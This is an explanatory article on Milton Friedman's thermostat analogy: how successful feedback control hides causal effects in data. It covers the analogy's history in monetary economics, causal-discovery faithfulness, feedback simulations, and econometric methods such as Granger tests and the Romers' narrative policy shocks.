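# Milton Friedman's thermostat: how successful control hides causal effects

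## The thermostat argument and where it came from

Milton Friedman's thermostat is an economic analogy for how successful control can hide a cause. When the weather turns cold, a thermostat makes the furnace burn more fuel, which keeps the house at the same temperature. Someone who later studies the records will see that fuel use varied while the indoor temperature did not, and might wrongly conclude that burning fuel does not heat houses. Economists can make the same mistake because central banks and governments act rather like thermostats, changing interest rates, the money supply or public spending to keep inflation or employment steady. The better they do this, the less their actions seem to matter. The name comes from the Canadian economics professor Nick Rowe, who took the image from Milton Friedman, the best-known advocate of the view that the quantity of money governs inflation. The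 reasoning is older than the image, and economists first used it against Friedman.

### A house in winter

Suppose that each litre of heating oil a furnace burns in a day lifts the indoor temperature 2°C above the temperature outside. With the thermostat at 20°C, three winter days look like this:

| Outside temperature | Fuel burned | Inside temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 5 litres | 20°C |
| 0°C | 10 litres | 20°C |
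| −10°C | 15 litres | 20°C |

The thermostat here is the *controller*, which adjusts one thing to keep another steady. It adjusts the *input*, fuel, to hold the *outcome*, the indoor temperature, at the *target*, 20°C. The weather is a *disturbance*, an influence on the outcome that the controller works to offset. Household thermostats do this by *feedback*, meaning that the input responds to the measured outcome. The furnace comes on when the room falls below the target, so the thermostat doesn't need to measure the outdoor temperature.

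An observer with only these records would find that fuel use has a perfect negative correlation with outside temperature, since every drop of 10 degrees goes with another 5 litres, and that inside temperature is correlated with neither. Yet both the weather and the fuel have large effects on the room, because the inside temperature equals the outside temperature plus 2 degrees for every litre. The thermostat in effect sets the number of litres at half the gap between 20°C and the outside temperature. Substituting that rule into the first equation shows that the two effects cancel, leaving the room at 20°C every day.

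Fuel use tripled between the mildest day and the coldest, and the house was no warmer for it. An owner who trusts these correlations switches off the furnace to save money, and on the next day of −10°C the house is at −10°C too. The records and the sums were correct. The owner's mistake was to infer that the temperature would have been the same without the fuel because fuel and temperature did not move together while the thermostat was running.

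### Friedman's article of 2003

Friedman (2003), in *The Fed's Thermostat*, an opinion article in the *Wall Street Journal* of 19 August, used the image of a thermostat to praise the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Fifteen years earlier, he had written in the same newspaper that no other major institution had so poor a record and so high a reputation. He still held that view of the Fed's first seven decades, but not of the years since. Friedman wrote that a chart of US inflation before the mid-1980s looks like the temperature of a room without a thermostat in a very changeable climate. After about 1985, it looks like the temperature of the same room with a reasonably good thermostat, set to a slowly falling temperature.

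To explain what the Fed had learned to do, Friedman used the quantity equation of money, MV = Py. M is the quantity of money, and V is its velocity, the number of times an average dollar changes hands in a year. P is the price level, and y is real output, the volume of goods and services that people buy. MV is total spending and Py is the value of everything sold, so the two must be equal, and Friedman called the equation a truism. It implies that money growth plus velocity growth roughly equals inflation plus output growth. A central bank that wants steady prices therefore has to adjust M to offset the effects of changes in V and y on prices. In the house analogy, money is the input, inflation is the outcome, and changes in velocity and output are the disturbances.

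In Friedman's account, velocity is ordinarily quite stable, but it was not in the 1990s. It climbed until 1997, when it stood nearly 20% above its trend, then fell back to trend by the second quarter of 2003. The Fed held money growth to 3.2% a year while velocity was rising, from 1988 to 1997, and raised it to 7.5% while velocity was falling. Inflation stayed low throughout. To see how both rates of money growth could produce the same inflation, suppose that output grows by 3% a year and the central bank wants inflation of 2%. Growth in money and growth in velocity must then add up to 5%, so money should grow by 3.2% a year when velocity rises by 1.8%, and by 7.5% when velocity falls by 2.5%.

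Friedman thought keeping prices stable was difficult because a change in money growth takes about two years to have much effect on them. A household thermostat can wait for the room to cool because a furnace warms it within the hour, but a central bank that waits for inflation to move is already late, so it also has to act on forecasts.

Friedman spends most of the rest of the article considering where the thermostat came from. He admired Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman since 1987, but did not think one man could explain the improvement, since central banks in New Zealand, Britain, Canada, Sweden and Australia had improved at about the same time. He preferred to explain it by a change of theory, saying that central bankers had stopped blaming inflation on rising costs and had made price stability their main goal.

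Friedman's 2003 article does not discuss the statistical fallacy, though its figures would illustrate it well. An observer who saw money growth more than double while inflation stayed low might well conclude that money has nothing to do with inflation. Friedman drew no lesson about correlations. He came closest when he told economists who feared that fast money growth would cause inflation later to look at velocity, which was back on trend. Later writers have often credited Friedman with more than this. *Why Macro Policy is Such a Bad Predictor of Macro Data*, a piece in the Capital Gains newsletter, describes the thermostat story as an old joke that Friedman coined about a macroeconomist who hears of the marvels of heating and air conditioning, but the 2003 article contains no such joke.

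### Rowe's econometricians and the driver

Rowe, who taught at Carleton University in Ottawa, added the observer who gets it wrong. In a post of 22 December 2010 on the economics blog *Worthwhile Canadian Initiative*, Rowe labelled the fuel M, the outside temperature V and the inside temperature P, to match the quantity equation, and imagined two econometricians studying the data. One sees that fuel use is high whenever it is cold outside, and infers that burning oil lowers the outside temperature. The other thinks that the cold makes the furnace burn more oil. They agree that neither the oil nor the weather affects the temperature indoors, so they turn the furnace off to save fuel.

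The econometrician who thinks the weather drives the furnace is right, but still wrongly takes the steady indoor temperature as proof that the furnace has no effect. Knowing why an input changes is not enough to avoid this mistake.

A second post, of 27 July 2012, was about why almost all economists were unaware of the idea, and used a car instead of a house as its example. Durusau (2012), in *…Milton Friedman’s thermostat [Perils of Observation]* reprinted the main passage. In the example, a passenger who doesn't know how gas pedals or hills affect a car watches a driver trying to hold a constant speed on a hilly road. The pedal and the road both go up and down, but with a skilled driver and a strong engine, the speed does not change. The passenger concludes that neither pedals nor hills affect speed.

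Bad control is easier to picture with the car than with the house. Suppose a hill would take 20 km/h off the car's speed, but the driver underestimates it and presses the pedal only hard enough to recover 15. At a target of 100 km/h, the car climbs at 95 with the pedal well down. If the driver misjudges descents by the same amount, it comes down the other side at 105 with the pedal nearly up. A passenger who plots speed against pedal position finds a clear correlation with the wrong sign, as if pressing the pedal slowed the car. A driver who overreacts to hills would produce a correlation with the right sign. Poor control therefore doesn't reliably reveal the pedal's true effect, because, as Rowe put it, the correlation could go either way, depending on the driver's errors.

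Rowe also said that no regression on both the pedal and the hills would help the passenger, which is a much stronger claim than he needed to make the parable's point.

### The argument before Friedman's thermostat

Rowe named the argument after Friedman and discussed the analogy under that name in 2016 on Macro Musings, the economist David Beckworth's podcast. Other economists had made the argument decades before Friedman's article.

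The thermostat was a common image for economic policy in the 1950s. Nelson (2007), in *Milton Friedman and U.S. Monetary History*, found it in the British politician Anthony Crosland's 1956 writing, where it stood for an ideal that real policy would never reach. The economist Clark Warburton had used it in 1953 when discussing policy rules that Friedman had proposed in the 1940s. These early uses did not concern the misreading of data.

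A 1963 volume of studies for the Commission on Money and Credit, a private inquiry into the American financial system, included a chapter by Friedman and David Meiselman that compared how well money and investment spending explained movements in the economy. Another chapter, by John Kareken and Robert Solow, dealt with delays in the effects of monetary policy and objected to this whole way of using data. Goldfeld and Blinder (1972), in *Some Implications of Endogenous Stabilization Policy*, discussed studies that estimate a policy's effect by regressing national income directly on policy variables. They called the warning that policy responses could ruin such estimates "as old as the oldest such study" and cited Kareken and Solow for it.

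The quarrel with Friedman was partly about timing. *The Lag in the Effect of Monetary Policy*, Hamburger's 1971 survey, recounts that Friedman and Anna Schwartz had studied 18 business cycles and found that money growth peaked on average about 16 months before business did and reached its low point about 12 months before. The lead varied a great deal from cycle to cycle. Friedman concluded that monetary policy worked with such a long and unpredictable delay that attempts to smooth the economy might make it less stable. Kareken and Solow thought that policy had substantial stabilizing power within six to nine months, but Thomas Mayer pointed out that the delays they had estimated, for the parts of spending they covered, were longer than Friedman's.

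Their objection to the method fared better. James Tobin, a Yale economist and a critic of Friedman's, told a Federal Reserve conference in 1969 that leads and lags are no evidence of causation, and credited the 1963 paper by Kareken, Solow and their co-authors with showing this. Tobin had tested the point with two model economies, one in which money had no causal influence on anything and another, based on Friedman's theory, in which money drove the business cycle. The first produced leads and lags that looked more like money causing income than the second's did, and that matched what Friedman and Schwartz had found in American data. According to Tobin, Friedman replied that he knew better than to think timing had anything to do with causation.

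Tobin also described the reverse of the thermostat problem, in which a passive central bank can create a correlation between money and income even if money has no effect on income. Friedman's followers complained that the Fed had for years supplied whatever money the economy demanded, letting the quantity rise in booms and fall in slumps. If so, Tobin argued, the close association between money and income reflected the Fed's own behavior, and nobody could also use it to prove that money moved income. A very good central bank can instead remove the correlation even when money does affect income. Economists call both cases *endogenous policy*, meaning policy that responds to the conditions it is meant to influence.

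In the United States, the main users of this argument were people who believed in government spending as a policy tool. By the early 1970s, regressions from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis were showing a large effect of money on national income and an effect of about zero for fiscal policy. Goldfeld and Blinder showed that if a government could foresee and offset every disturbance, such a regression would estimate the effect of its spending as exactly zero, however powerful that spending really was. The St. Louis result could therefore mean that American fiscal policy was useless or that it was superb. Goldfeld and Blinder did not believe it was superb, since other explanations also fitted the numbers.

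Monetarists had also made the thermostat argument before Friedman's 2003 article. Nelson quotes the British economist Alan Walters, who wrote in 1966 that if a monetary authority tried to steady income growth and succeeded perfectly, money growth would vary and income growth would not. Levis Kochin, a student of Friedman's, took up the same problem in his 1973 doctoral thesis at Chicago.

Friedman showed little interest in the thermostat argument for a long time. In 1984 he granted that successful stabilization would make money vary a lot while the economy varied little, but replied that in the data output was unstable when money was. He therefore did not think the Fed was acting like a thermostat. By early 2000 he had changed his mind about the recent past. Since 1992 the growth of money had varied a good deal while output had been steady, and he now thought skilful policy was a major reason.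 In June 2003 the *Financial Times* quoted him as saying that targets for the quantity of money had not been a success. Some commentators announced that he had recanted, and he decided to set out his position at length in the *Wall Street Journal* article.

Friedman came to accept a version of the statistical point, but according to Nelson, he used the thermostat to explain only some of the looseness in the quarter-to-quarter relationship between money and income, and still thought that steady income over longer periods needed fairly steady money. In a last paper, in 2006, he credited the new stability of output to money growth having become much less variable over the decades. Nelson cautions that the thermostat explanation offers no way to tell whether a weak correlation between money and income means that policymakers are making good use of a stable relationship or that the relationship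 has changed.

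## What theory and simulation show about data from a controlled system

Rowe's stronger claim was that the passenger could not discover what the pedal does even by also recording the hills. In the passage that Durusau reprinted, Rowe argued that if the driver is skilled, the pedal position is perfectly correlated with the slope, so no regression can separate their effects. If the driver is unskilled, the speed varies, but Rowe thought a regression would then pick up the driver's forecast errors rather than the pedal's true effect. People who knew more econometrics than Rowe disagreed, and whether they were right depends on what sort of errors the driver makes.

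### Regression with an imperfect thermostat

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2021), in *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference*, turned the problem into an exercise for students. A householder measures the outside temperature each morning and sets a heating and cooling system to keep the house at a target, say 20°C:

C = X − 20 + e₁

Y = X − C + e₂

X is the outside temperature, C is the number of degrees of cooling (negative when the system heats), and Y is the inside temperature. e₁ is the householder's error in measuring and setting, and e₂ is random fluctuation indoors. Suppose that X, e₁ and e₂ are independent, with standard deviations (typical distances from the average) of 10, 1 and 1 degrees.

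Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = 20 − e₁ + e₂. The weather term cancels, so inside and outside temperatures are uncorrelated. Cooling and inside temperature both depend on e₁, but their correlation is only −0.07, too weak to distinguish from zero with 100 days of records.

A regression of Y on both X and C recovers the true effects, +1 for the weather and −1 for cooling. In effect it compares days with the same outside temperature, on which cooling differs only because of the householder's errors, and each extra degree of cooling leaves the house a degree cooler. Rowe was right that such an estimate comes entirely from the controller's errors, but when those errors are unrelated to anything else that affects the house, they vary the cooling much as an experiment would.

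Data from other kinds of householder are less helpful for estimating the effect of cooling. The true effect is −1 in every row of this table, and the standard error is the typical sampling error in the estimate.

| How the householder sets the cooling | Correlation of cooling with inside temperature | Estimated effect of cooling, from a regression on X and C | Standard error with 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
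| With errors of about 1 degree | −0.07 | −1 | 0.1 |
| With errors of about 0.1 degree | −0.001 | −1 | 1 |
| With no errors | 0 | None possible | – |
| With errors of about 1 degree, also offsetting heat that the observer doesn't record | −0.07 | −0.1 | 0.04 |
| Offsetting nine tenths of the weather, with no errors | +0.7 | None possible | – |

Cutting the errors to a tenth of a degree makes the estimate ten times less precise, and regaining the lost precision would take 10,000 days of records. With no errors, C always equals X − 20, so the two variables are *collinear* (one is an exact linear function of the other). Rowe's first reason then holds however long the records are.

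The fourth row shows a more misleading case. Suppose sunshine through the windows adds heat that varies with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. The householder adjusts the cooling for it, but the observer has no record of it. Among days with the same outside temperature, most of the variation in cooling is then a response to the sun, and it leaves the house no cooler because it only offsets the sun's heat. The regression puts the effect of cooling at a tenth of its true size, with a small standard error that makes the estimate look reliable. More data would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

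The householder in the last row, like the driver who underestimates every hill, adds only 0.9 of a degree of cooling for each extra degree outside, so cooling seems to heat the house. Adding X to the regression doesn't help, because C is still an exact function of X. Rowe's second reason is correct for this kind of driver but wrong for one whose foot slips at random. The American Prospect applied Rowe's point to election campaigns, where a tactic common among losers may be the best one available in races that are already difficult.

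### Faithfulness

The same problem affects algorithms for *causal discovery*, which are meant to infer what causes what from patterns of dependence in data. Most of these algorithms assume *faithfulness*, roughly that causally connected variables are also statistically dependent. More exactly, they assume that any independence in the data, including independence between two variables once others are held fixed, follows from which variables affect which, not from the particular strengths of those effects.

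*Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2008) uses a well-known example about birth control pills to show how the faithfulness assumption can fail. The pill promotes blood clots through a chemical in the blood, but it also reduces them by preventing pregnancy, which itself promotes clots. If the two effects balanced exactly, women on the pill would have clots as often as other women, and an algorithm that assumes faithfulness would find no connection between the pill and clots.

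The usual defence is that exact balance is too improbable to worry about. If the strengths of the effects come from any smooth probability distribution, the probability that they cancel exactly is zero. Shalizi's house example seems to support this, since the inside temperature would be independent of the weather if the householder offset exactly 1 degree for each degree of change outside, but not if the householder offset 0.999 degrees.

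Thermostat settings are not chosen at random, however. In *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, Andersen (2013) compares the argument to one about fractions. A number drawn at random from the number line has zero probability of being a fraction, yet people encounter fractions all the time because the numbers they use aren't drawn at random. Her biological example is a sea slug that lives in estuaries, where the saltiness of the water changes greatly with tide and season. Two pumps in its muscle cells together hold the concentration of salts steady over a wide range of conditions. Slugs with badly matched pumps would have died young, so this balance is normal among living slugs even though it would be a coincidence among all possible ones.

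People can also balance opposing effects on purpose. In an example from the philosopher Daniel Steel, a city improves its roads and expects faster driving to cause more fatal accidents. To save money, it hires only as many extra police as it needs to prevent the increase. If the planners judge this well, the number of deaths stays the same, although both the roads and the police affect it.

Andersen adds that even an approximate balance can hide a causal effect. With limited measurements, a very weak dependence looks the same as none, and a scientist who doesn't yet know the causal structure can't tell which it is.

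### Feedback in a simulation

Shalizi's householder acts on the outside temperature and never checks the inside one. Most real controllers use feedback, which Shalizi's post describes as "a mechanism for persistently violating faithfulness". Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple controller of this kind:

rate of change of input = 100 × (target − outcome)

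outcome = input + disturbance

The controller raises the input while the outcome is below target and lowers it while the outcome is above. It corrects an error in about a hundredth of a second, and the disturbance drifts at random over about a second, so the controller easily keeps up. Kennaway held the target at zero and ran the simulation for 1,000 seconds. The disturbance varied 23 times as much as the outcome.

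The input acts directly on the outcome, but the two correlated at 0.002. The input and the disturbance correlated at −0.999, although neither acts directly on the other and the controller has no sensor for the disturbance. The disturbance influences the input only through the outcome, yet neither the disturbance nor the input has a detectable correlation with the outcome.

The near-zero correlation between input and outcome does not depend on any fine balance, so the argument about improbable coincidences does not apply. With the target at zero, the outcome is proportional to the speed at which the input is changing. A quantity that ends a period where it started has zero correlation with its own rate of change, because it passes through each level as often on the way down as on the way up. Making the controller stronger or weaker doesn't restore the correlation, and neither does collecting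 more data. When Kennaway made the disturbance ten times faster than the controller's response, control broke down, but the correlation was still zero.

An observer who measured the disturbance perfectly could still recover the input's effect, since the outcome is exactly the sum of input and disturbance. Kennaway then supposed that a tenth of the disturbance's variance went unmeasured. The sum of the input and the measured part of the disturbance correlated with the outcome at only 0.13, because the unmeasured part, though small compared with the whole disturbance, varied seven times as much as the outcome. A regression calculated from his figures estimates the input's effect at about 0.02, when the true effect is 1. A smaller unmeasured disturbance can ruin the estimate when control is better.

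Even under feedback control, input and outcome can correlate if the target varies. Slime Mold Time Mold's blog post *Control and Correlation* (2022) proposed as a general rule that the input of a properly working control system won't correlate with what it controls, but this holds only while the target is constant. When Kennaway let the target vary as much as the disturbance did, and independently of it, the outcome followed the target closely and the correlation between input and outcome rose to 0.72. Similarly, if somebody keeps changing a house's thermostat setting for reasons unrelated to the weather, higher fuel use will go with warmer rooms.

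### Whether the data can give a warning

An algorithm that detected data from a controlled system could at least return no answer. Zhang and Spirtes argued that such detection is often possible. In their thermostat example, an observer records the furnace and the temperature at a series of moments. Turning on the furnace affects the temperature at the next moment, which affects the furnace after that, and so on, but the temperature much later is the same whether or not the furnace was turned on. Each variable in the chain depends on the one before it, but the last is independent of the first. No causal graph without loops would faithfully produce that pattern, so a suitable test can in principle detect that the faithfulness assumption has failed. They proved, under two other standard assumptions, that a failure can go undetected only if the graph contains a triangle, meaning three variables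 each directly connected to the other two.

Shalizi's house is such a triangle, since the weather affects the cooling, the cooling affects the inside temperature, and the weather also affects the inside temperature directly. Given enough daily records, an algorithm would find that the two temperatures are independent and that both are related to cooling. It would output a graph that fits the data perfectly, in which both temperatures influence the cooling and nothing influences the inside temperature. If the errors are normally distributed, Shalizi's model produces exactly the same data as one in which the inside temperature varies on its own and cooling equals X − 0.5Y − 10 plus noise. The regression gave the right answer earlier only because the observer already knew that cooling affects the room temperature and not the reverse.

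So the dispute over detection is partly about what the observer has recorded. Zhang and Spirtes thought the undetectable cases, which need exact cancellation, were mostly unlikely, but they named control of the macroeconomy, which Friedman and Rowe were writing about, as a notable exception.

Andersen objected that a household thermostat is too simple to represent the controllers found in living things. She says in a footnote that her slug's pumps do not form the triangle that Zhang and Spirtes's methods could detect, but this reverses their result, since the detectable failures of faithfulness are the ones without a triangle. Kennaway has a stronger objection, which is that Zhang and Spirtes's theorem covers only graphs without loops, and feedback is a loop. When he checked his simulated data anyway, each set was faithful to some causal graph but never to the true one, so a test could not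 have found an inconsistency.

Algorithms in use may miss even a failure of faithfulness that is detectable in principle. Zhang and Spirtes describe a bell that usually rings when two tossed coins differ and seldom when they match. Whether the bell rings is independent of each coin taken alone, and they count this failure as detectable. Ramazi and Kalantari (2026), in *Structure Learning for Unfaithful Distributions*, report that a standard algorithm can miss relations of this type, as can versions of it that assume less than full faithfulness.

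Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, accepts that feedback makes failures of faithfulness common but denies that they do much harm. The main example is the Watt governor, which steadies a steam engine by letting in less steam when the engine speeds up. A brief change in the engine's load alters its speed for a moment but has no effect a hundred steps later, while a lasting change alters the long-run speed. Weinberger argues that the brief change is a cause of speed on the short time scale but not on the long one, and that a model for either scale can be correct. In the same way, turning on an oven in a room with a thermostat does not cause the room's long-run temperature. Weinberger adds that Steel's planners would probably use feedback too, watching the number of deaths and hiring police when it rose.

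This is a good answer for someone asking about the oven, but it doesn't help an owner who is thinking of switching off the furnace, because that would disable the controller. *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (Blom and Mooij, 2021) states this limitation explicitly. It defines causes in a settled system by the effects of lasting changes, and assumes that the system settles again afterwards. Blom and Mooij studied *perfect adaptation*, in which a variable responds to a lasting change at first and then returns to its old value. They showed that data collected after the system settles can lead algorithms to draw causal arrows in the wrong direction. They also found conditions under which experimental data can reveal the adaptation, and tried their method on measurements of proteins that carry signals inside cells. They suggest that perfect adaptation may be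 one reason algorithms disagree with the arrows in biologists' accepted diagrams.

A dependence can also disappear where nothing is under control. *When Dependence Disappears* (2026) considers effects that change sign as conditions change. If more predators slow the growth of prey in one phase of a cycle and speed it up in another, and the phases last equally long, predator numbers and prey growth may look nearly independent in the pooled data. The paper's ecological example doesn't really involve a change of sign, since prey declining under predation and prey recovering when predators decline both show the same negative effect. The arithmetic still holds for any effect that does reverse. Prey growth varies freely here, unlike the temperature of a well-heated house, and an observer who separated the phases would see the effect in each. The paper grants that exact cancellation is rare in such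 systems but argues that near-cancellation is enough to mislead. A controller, by contrast, keeps restoring the balance when something upsets it.

### Does the argument beg the question?

Jason Smith, a physicist who writes about economics, thinks the thermostat argument is invalid. In a 2017 post on the blog Information Transfer Economics, he argued that a scientist who had only the records of the car at a constant 100 km/h would have no evidence that anything affects its speed. The simplest model of those records is that the speed is 100. Replying that the pedal matters and the driver is skilled assumes what is in dispute. If other evidence shows that the pedal matters, that evidence settles the question and the thermostat story adds nothing. Smith granted that Friedman had a stronger case, because he could point to decades of bad control before the period of good control, though Smith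 disputed what those decades show about money and inflation.

In *Let's not assume that* (2018), Smith argued further that if economists assume central banks are so skilful that their policies leave no trace in the data, no data can prove them wrong. A central bank with no influence would produce the same lack of correlation. He recommended starting from the assumption that policy has no effect. In *Milton Friedman's Thermostat, redux* (2019), a comic dialogue, Friedman's ghost keeps telling the thermostat story when asked for evidence that monetary policy affects inflation.

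The objection conflates two conclusions someone might draw from the thermostat. The first is that a missing correlation does not show that the input has no effect. This is correct and does not beg the question. Someone who infers that the pedal does nothing because it is uncorrelated with speed is relying on a general rule, and one possible counterexample is enough to refute it. The second conclusion is that a missing correlation shows that there is a hidden effect. Smith is right to reject this, because a pedal connected to nothing would also be uncorrelated with speed.

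A missing correlation is weaker evidence against an effect when good control was more likely to begin with. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that an input works and that it does nothing. If the input works, there is a 20% chance that control is good enough to hide the correlation, and otherwise the correlation would be plain to see. Finding no correlation should then lower the observer's confidence that the input works from 50% to about 17%. If good control were certain, the confidence should stay at 50%, and no probability of good control would make it rise.

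Smith doesn't mention another difference between a useless input and a well-controlled one. In a house with a useless furnace, the inside temperature follows the weather. If an observer knows from other houses that cold weather cools rooms, a room that stays at 20°C through a hard winter needs an explanation, and the obvious one is a furnace that burns most on the coldest days. Kennaway describes a procedure based on this idea, the *test for the controlled variable*, which he takes from William Powers's work on behaviour. The experimenter applies a disturbance that ought to change some quantity through an obvious mechanism. If the quantity hardly moves, something is probably controlling it, and whatever changes to oppose the disturbance may be the controller's input. For example, a candle beside a thermostat makes the furnace burn less and leaves the rest of the room cooler, which would baffle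 anyone who didn't know the thermostat was there.

The test requires independent knowledge of what the disturbance would do if nothing opposed it. This is easy to get for room temperature, but economists have much less of it for inflation. The disturbance must also be small enough for the controller to offset. Larger disturbances can be informative in a different way. Rowe advised watching the car on a hill so steep that it slows down even with the pedal on the floor. The driver can offset the effect of gentler slopes but not all of this one, so the hill's effect appears in the car's speed.

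## How economists look for the effects of a policy that responds to events

Economists can't choose which hills an economy will meet, so they began with the ordinary record of policy and income. The best-known attempt was the St. Louis equation, which Leonall Andersen and Jerry Jordan of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis published in 1968. It regresses the change in national income on changes in money (M) and government spending (G), in the current quarter and several earlier ones:

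change in income = a + m₀ΔM(now) + m₁ΔM(last quarter) + … + g₀ΔG(now) + g₁ΔG(last quarter) + … + e

The sum of the m's is the estimated effect of money, and e stands for everything else that moves income. The estimate is right only if changes in money are unrelated to e. Suppose each point of money growth really adds one point to income growth, and half the variance of money growth is random. If the other half comes from the central bank offsetting half of every disturbance, a regression of income on money will estimate money's effect as zero. If it comes from the central bank letting money rise with demand, which makes every disturbance half as large again, the same regression will estimate the effect as two.

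Using only earlier changes in money, which current income cannot have caused, may not solve the problem. Cagan (1989) explains why in *Money-Income Causality*, a review of 25 years of this debate. Booms and slumps last for several quarters. If income affects money within the quarter, then last quarter's money is related to last quarter's income, which is related to this quarter's, and money seems to lead income even when it has no effect on it. Cagan worried less about money responding to forecasts of income, because policymakers seldom acted on forecasts more than a quarter or two ahead. He also pointed out that a central bank trying to offset what it foresees would not normally create a positive correlation between money and income.

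### Tests of timing

In 1969 Clive Granger proposed a more careful test. Money "Granger-causes" income if past money improves a prediction of income that already uses all other available information. Christopher Sims applied the idea in 1972 to American data for 1949 to 1968, and found that money helped to predict income but income did not help to predict money. Nagel and Parker (2003) recount in *Empirical Macroeconomics* how fragile this finding proved. Feige and Pearce changed the statistical filter and found no causality in either direction, and in 1980 Sims found much weaker evidence for money after adding an interest rate. Nagel and Parker also give an example of how the test can go wrong. People buy heavy clothes in autumn, before the cold arrives, so the test might indicate that buying clothes causes cold weather.

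With a good controller, the test can make the opposite mistake. Wen (2005), in *The Effectiveness of Monetary Policy*, assumes that the central bank sets money by a fixed rule, m = αs, where s is the state of the economy. In simplified form, next period's state is As + Bm, where B is the real effect of money. Substituting the rule turns this into (A + αB)s. Someone who knows s can't improve the forecast by adding m, so the test finds no causality whether B is zero or large. If A is 0.9 and αB is −0.5, policy cuts the share of a disturbance that lasts into the next period from 90% to 40%, but an observer who has only seen the economy with the policy in place can't know that.

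Later versions of the test, called *vector autoregressions*, predict several variables from the past values of all of them, then study what happens after a variable differs from its prediction. Like Shalizi's regression on the householder's errors, they therefore depend on the controller's departures from its usual rule, which are small. Wen cites a 1996 analysis by Leeper, Sims and Zha in which most specifications attributed little or none of the variation in American output and prices since 1960 to shifts in monetary policy, while much of the movement in the policy instruments was a systematic response to the economy. The three economists remarked that good policy would produce this result. Cagan had a similar complaint. When he ran such a regression, it removed most of the rise and fall of money growth over the business cycle, which was the variation that he and other monetarists thought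 mattered. The quarterly deviations that remained were about a third of a percent.

Central banks also act on forecasts that use information missing from the regression. This biases the estimates, as unrecorded sunshine did in the house example.

### Why the correlation broke down in the 1980s

Meanwhile, the disputed correlation between money and income disappeared. Milton Friedman had written in 1984 that income was still following M1, a narrow measure of money made up mainly of cash and checking deposits, and that faster money growth would soon bring higher inflation. *Monetary Policy Without Quantity Variables* (Benjamin Friedman, 1988) added later data. The correlation between income growth and the previous quarter's money growth had been 0.45 from late 1979 to the end of 1983, but it was −0.10 from 1984 to mid-1987. Adding two more two-year periods to the original five changed the correlation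 between money growth and inflation from 0.70 to −0.23. M1 had grown by 10.8% a year for five years while inflation stayed modest, and Benjamin Friedman concluded that money growth had been irrelevant to anything that mattered for policy.

Nelson later defended part of Milton Friedman's claim, that the relation between money and income was unusually close from 1981 on. In revised data, income's correlation with the previous quarter's money growth was 0.66 for 1981 to 1983, compared with at most 0.52 at any lag for 1960 to 1979. Alan Blinder had reported a strong negative correlation for nearly the same years, but only between money and income in the same quarter. Nelson did not defend the inflation forecasts, and Milton Friedman came to regard the close relation as a "hot streak" that ended in 1984.

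Neither side's correlations are strong evidence. Even if quarters were independent of each other, a correlation of 0.66 over 12 quarters would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9, and Benjamin Friedman's −0.10 comes from only 14 quarters. His other evidence is stronger. The ratio of M1 to income had fallen by about 3% a year for two decades, then began to rise, and by 1987 it was two thirds above its old trend. St. Louis equations with M1 accounted for 32% of the variation in income growth from 1960 to 1979, but only 2% from 1970 to 1986.

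Better control is one possible explanation for the low correlation between money growth and inflation after 1982. Nelson notes that William Poole argued in 1995 that roughly optimal policy had produced it. Another possible explanation is that people wanted to hold more money. Interest rates fell along with inflation after 1982, so people gave up less interest by keeping wealth in a checking account, and the demand for M1 is very sensitive to that loss. The third is financial innovation, because new kinds of account and the end of limits on the interest that banks could pay changed what M1 was measuring.

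Comparing money with velocity can't show which explanation is right. Good control would make money growth rise whenever velocity growth fell, and the data may well show this pattern. But economists calculate velocity by dividing income by money, so the same pattern would appear whenever income grew steadily, even if money had no effect on income. A useful test needs an independent estimate of how much money people wanted to hold, such as one based on interest rates and the dates when new accounts became available. It also needs evidence that the central bank was adjusting the quantity of money on purpose.

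For M1 in the 1980s, such evidence favours money demand and innovation over skilful control of money. The Federal Reserve suspended its M1 target in 1982 and went back to steering short-term interest rates, which became much steadier from month to month. Benjamin Friedman found little connection between the remaining movements in interest rates and money growth. M1 was therefore no longer the input, and its correlation with income was little guide to how well the Fed was controlling anything. Milton Friedman went back to M2, a broader measure that includes savings deposits, and pointed out in 1988 that over five years it had grown by 7.5% a year and income by 7.4%. Matching averages over one period are weak evidence too, and the quarterly St. Louis equation had failed almost as badly with M2 as with M1.

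### Looking for a change of target

In *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz had taken another approach, using historical records to find out why the money supply changed. Nagel and Parker describe Friedman and Schwartz's account of the panic of 1907. In October, losses at banks that had speculated in mining stocks set off a run on the banking system. The money supply, which had fallen 2.5% since May, fell another 5% by February, and business activity contracted sharply. The panic might have caused that contraction whatever happened to money. Cagan answers a similar objection about the slump of 1929 to 1933 by pointing to the panic of 1914, when a law of 1908 let banks issue emergency notes. The money stock did not fall much, and no severe contraction followed. Any two panics differ in other ways too, but Friedman and Schwartz had nearly a century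 of episodes to compare.

Christina and David Romer turned this *narrative approach* into a statistical method in 1989. In *Does Monetary Policy Matter?*, Romer and Romer (2023) repeated the work with better records. They looked for *policy shocks*, changes in policy that were not responses to the current or forecast state of the real economy, in the detailed records of Federal Reserve policy meetings from 1946 to 2016. Participants had expected most of these records to stay confidential. An episode counted as a contractionary shock if policymakers thought output was about normal, decided that the existing rate of inflation was too high, acted to reduce it, and accepted that output and employment might suffer. It counted as an expansionary shock if they decided that a stable level of unemployment was too high and accepted the risk of inflation.

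In 1987 and much of 1988, for example, the Fed tightened policy gradually because it feared that inflation would rise. The Romers exclude these moves because policymakers were only trying to hold demand steady against forces pushing it up. By December 1988, most members wanted inflation to fall and were willing to risk a weaker economy, so the Romers date a shock to that month. In the house analogy, they discard the days when the furnace burned more because of the cold and keep the days when somebody turned the thermostat down. Kennaway's simulation showed why this could work. The correlation between input and outcome returned once the target varied independently of the disturbance.

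The Romers found ten shocks, nine contractionary and one expansionary (January 1972). They then compared unemployment, output and inflation after the shocks with forecasts based on each variable's own recent history. Unemployment begins to rise about five months after a contractionary shock and is 1.6 percentage points higher after 27 months, more than half the rise in a typical recession. Output is 4.4% lower after nine quarters. Both effects have largely disappeared after five years. Inflation takes a year to start falling and ends up about 1.5 percentage points lower, but this estimate is less certain, and inflation generally rose after three of the contractionary shocks.

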